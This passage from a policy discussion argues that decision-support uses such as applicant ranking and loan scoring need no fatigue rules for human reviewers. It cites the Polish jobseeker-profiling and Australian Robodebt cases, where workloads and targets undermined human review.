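### Uses that need no fatigue rule

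Ranking job applicants, grading exams and scoring loan applications don't need rules on night shifts or watch length if a person can review the result before it takes effect. A tired reviewer can stop and continue the next day. These uses can still do serious harm, so reviewers need enough time for each case, and the people affected need a way to challenge the result.

The EDPS gives two examples in which better-rested staff would have made little difference. Polish employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into categories, but they had excessive workloads, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australian officials were supposed to review the debt notices issued under the Robodebt scheme, but targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. In offices like these, regulators should look at targets and at what happens to staff who disagree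 with the system.

Low-risk tools, such as a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, need no fatigue rule either. The same goes for a more dangerous system that has passed tests showing it can stop safely without help. Its owner may need somebody to restart it in the morning, but the law shouldn't require anyone to watch it all night.
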